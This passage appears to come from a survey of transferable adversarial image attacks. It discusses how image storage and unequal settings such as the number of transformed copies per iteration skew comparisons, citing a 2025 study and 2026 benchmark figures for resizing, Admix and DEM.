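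Researchers also differ in how they store the finished images. Some papers test images with fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files cannot store. With steps of 1.6, most of the changed values are fractional during an attack, and saving the image rounds them. Wang and colleagues recommend saving images as PNG or JPG files before testing them, as a real attacker would have to do.

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 attacks within categories of similar methods and examines the effect of unequal settings. With matched settings, an early attack that randomly resizes and pads the image outperformed all later similar attacks. The important setting for such attacks is the number of transformed copies per iteration, since each copy needs its own gradient evaluation.

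The 2026 benchmark also shows this problem. Random resizing with one copy per iteration averaged 49.6% over all 13 models. Admix, a later attack that mixes in parts of other images and uses many copies, averaged 56.6%. But DEM, which averages the gradients of several randomly resized copies, reached 68.1%, so Admix's lead over single-copy resizing may come largely from computing more gradients.
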